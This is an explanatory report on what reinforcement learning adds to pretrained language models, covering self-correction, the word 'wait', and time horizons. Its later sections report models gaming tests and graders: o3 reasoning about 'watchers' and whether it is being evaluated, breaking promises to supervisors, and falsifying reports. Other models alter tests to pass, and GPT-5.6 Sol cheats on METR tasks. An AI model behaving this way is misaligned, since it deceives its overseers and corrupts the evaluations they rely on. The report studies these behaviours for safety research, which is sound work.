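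GPU-hours overstate the computation in reinforcement learning relative to pretraining, because processors spend much of a reinforcement learning run generating answers, which uses them less efficiently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes in its cost estimates that processors reach 5 to 20 per cent of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that its efficiency has probably improved a great deal since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

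### Correcting errors before reinforcement learning

Reasoning models often go back partway through an answer to correct a mistake. DeepSeek, which developed the early open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, attributed this behaviour to reinforcement learning. Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tests whether the behaviour is present before that stage.

The researchers used 40 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each checkpoint a problem and a line of reasoning with deliberate errors that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. The problems came from six sets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. In 231 of the 240 combinations of problem set and checkpoint, the model reached the right answer at least once.

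One right answer is weak evidence, because the two mathematics sets have more than 8,000 problems each. The researchers also counted every right answer as a correction, even if the model never mentioned the error and may have solved the problem from scratch. Better evidence is that accuracy rose with pretraining compute, with a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.84 with the logarithm of compute, depending on the problem set. On five of the six sets, the rate at which models explicitly pointed out an error correlated about as strongly with the logarithm of compute.

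Self-correction can appear very early in training. After 38 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of its training run, the 7-billion-parameter model continued one flawed solution by writing that "42.6 is not a whole number" and starting again.

Models were worse at correcting their own errors than planted ones. They corrected at least one of their own errors in 154 of the 240 combinations (64 per cent). This test was deliberately difficult, since it included only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had got wrong. With more pretraining compute, models clearly became more likely to generate text acknowledging a mistake (correlations of 0.49 to 0.88), but on most problem sets their accuracy improved much less consistently (0.09 to 0.69).

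These correlations don't isolate training duration, because compute depends on model size as well as the number of tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 875 billion tokens uses the same compute as training a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion. Some of the growth may come from model size.

To find out how much the added word mattered, Essential AI compared "Wait," with no prompt at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even with no prompt, later checkpoints recovered from more errors. The results with "Wait," closely followed

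accuracy = e · a_told + (1 − e) · a_none

where e is how often the model points out an error after "Wait,", a_told is its accuracy when the prompt states that there is a mistake, and a_none is its accuracy with no prompt, counting only answers that don't mention an error. If these were 40, 60 and 20 per cent, for example, accuracy with "Wait," would be 36 per cent. The word therefore helps mainly by making the model more likely to acknowledge the error, and the model often has the ability to fix it already.

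Pretrained models seldom use this ability without prompting. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that it reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6 per cent of cases. They then took solutions by a fine-tuned version of the model, cut each one off just before it wrote "wait", and had the pretrained model continue. The pretrained model now reconsidered its reasoning in 18.6 per cent of cases, while the fine-tuned version did so almost every time.

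That version was trained on another reasoning model's written answers, with no reinforcement learning of its own, so the contrast between 0.6 and nearly 100 per cent doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. But Zhu and colleagues also found that the pretrained model's internal activity already differed between points that led to reflection and similar points that did not. They took the average activity at the points that led to reflection and subtracted the average at the others. Adding this difference to a model's activity made reflection more frequent and raised accuracy by up to 12 per cent. Suppressing it shortened answers by more than 32 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

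### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In OLMo-3 7B, it occurred about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of general pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. In mid-training, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from selected material, which for OLMo-3 included worked reasoning. The word became a hundred times more common when the training text changed, so its late appearance is poor evidence that the model needed longer training.

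The pattern also held in other models. Kou and colleagues counted a model as using the word if it appeared at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens of the model's output.

| Model before the later training | Later training | Models that then use "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use "wait" | Reinforcement learning alone | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Doesn't use "wait" | Fine-tuning on written reasoning | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
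| Uses "wait" | Reinforcement learning | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the 18 runs with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. One model based on Qwen2.5-32B improved from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent, yet it wrote "wait" only 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. Some of that gain may have come from learning the required answer format, since the pretrained model did badly with the prompt the researchers used.

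The one exception started from Qwen3-4B. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. Afterwards, it wrote the word about 126 times in the same amount of text, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suspect the word was latent in the pretrained model, whose training had included extra reasoning material.

Reinforcement learning can greatly strengthen a habit that a model already has. In one OLMo-3 run, the rate of the word "wait" rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens and ended at 12.4. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same pretrained model with their own version of the method, the rate fell slightly. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 examples to teach it to use "wait", which brought the rate to 7.5. After 400 reinforcement updates, the word had disappeared from a sample of 3 million tokens, although accuracy had risen from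 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. Allowing much longer answers didn't prevent this, so the length limit alone doesn't explain it.

A model can of course check its work without writing "wait", or write it without checking anything. Kou and colleagues therefore gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1 per cent of the solutions with an error and 19.9 per cent of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7 and 25.4 per cent. The standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

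d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29. The model wrote "wait" more readily everywhere, but it also became better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

### Strengthening and creating behaviour

These results favour the view that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that pretraining has already produced. Kou and colleagues cite several earlier studies that reach the same conclusion about reasoning in general. One reason to expect this is that training can reinforce only what the model does in at least some attempts. With 8,192 answers per update, as in the Kwaipilot run, a behaviour that occurs in 0.6 per cent of answers appears about 49 times per update, while one that occurs in one in a million answers appears about eight times in 1,000 updates.

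The Kwaipilot team found that words associated with rechecking, hesitating and trying another approach became more frequent during training, and concluded that the model was developing an ability to verify its work. But their list of hesitation words included "but" and "maybe", which have many other uses. They also didn't test whether their starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, could already correct errors when prompted, as Essential AI did with OLMo-2. The strengthening of an existing ability would explain their observation at least as well as the creation of a new one.

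Changes in how a model uses words are better evidence that reinforcement learning creates something. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined part of o3's reinforcement training. Early on, the model rarely used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in its reasoning. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. The model apparently developed this use of existing words during the run.

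Strengthening existing parts can also produce a combination that the pretrained model would almost never have produced. If a solution needs four steps and a model takes each one with a probability of 10 per cent, it completes all four once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems, which need only one or two of the steps, raises each probability to 50 per cent, it completes all four once in 16 attempts. The model can then solve the harder problem often enough to learn from the reward. A possible example is the Kwaipilot team's model, which began to write short programs to check its mathematical answers after training on both mathematics and programming. A pretrained model that never pursues a goal over many steps may therefore already have most of the parts it needs to learn to do so.

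### Awareness of tests and graders

A model that plans to get a high score benefits from knowing how its answers are scored. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term "metagaming" for reasoning about rewards, monitoring or grading that the task itself doesn't mention. They studied checkpoints from before any safety training. On tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, the proportion of answers in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during the training run. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, first reported this increase in 2025.

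None of the run's training tasks were tests of this kind, so the model didn't learn the habit by practising on them. Metagaming also rose on a task where the length of reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase. On tests of ability, the model reasoned more about how its work would be graded, but it never said that it might be in a test of alignment.

The model also didn't become much better at distinguishing tests from real use when asked directly, which suggests that it mainly became more inclined to raise the subject. On one task, where the model reads that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment, it talked about being evaluated much more as the run progressed. There was no such increase in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The behaviour therefore depended on whether underperforming would help the model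 get deployed.

More reasoning about tests didn't clearly change the model's behavior. In the task that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. Later safety training reduced metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent on a task about falsifying records. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. The researchers could count only what the model wrote, so they don't know whether it stopped reasoning in this way or just stopped writing it down.

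### Reward-seeking across a run

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoid relying on written reasoning by changing what a model believes and observing what it then does. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its answers. Their method has three steps:

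1. They generate thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and some other authority, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They compare how often the two copies write code in the first way.

The measure is

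gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), with logit(R) = ln(R / (1 − R))

R₁ is how often the model uses that style when it believes the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it uses the style when it believes the other authority prefers it. A positive gap (R₁ − R₂) means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other authority's. The documents have to give the two authorities opposing preferences because, in early experiments, models that read about only one authority's preference assumed that others shared it.

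Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from the same o3 run. On average over 14 programming tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The trend was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on longer ones from a standard programming benchmark.

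They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise after reading each set of documents.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
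| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it was given any documents. The checkpoints differed similarly in a test about falsifying reports.

Models that had learned to cheat in training were also more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks, and both learned to pass by altering the tests. On one coding style, the grader's preference shifted the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

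This is the most direct evidence so far that longer training can make a language model more goal-directed, because it follows one model through one run. The model's tendency to satisfy the grader affected both trivial style choices and decisions about honesty, as we would expect if it had a general objective. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and the weaker results on some tasks support that caution. Their definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it to protect another goal.

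The evidence comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks and always before safety training. The researchers expect continued reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking in general, because trying to satisfy the grader works in almost any task. That is plausible, but other runs reward different things, and Kou and colleagues found that one version of reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that another weakens. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2026 reports of models acting outside their authorised scope, but these don't show how much the length of training contributed.

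### Longer tasks

Short tests can't show whether a model keeps working towards the same goal for hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need to do the task.

A longer horizon is evidence of greater ability, but it doesn't show that a model has acquired a more stable objective. Suppose a model has the same chance λ of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its probability of completing a task of T hours is e^(−λT), so its horizon is

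T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ

The horizon is about 7 hours if λ is 0.1 and about 14 hours if λ is 0.05. A model that makes mistakes half as often can therefore complete tasks twice as long, even if its goals stay the same.

Cheating makes success on long tasks harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues report that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Counting attempts that involved cheating as successes overstates how long a task a model can complete as intended, but counting them as failures may understate what it could do without cheating.
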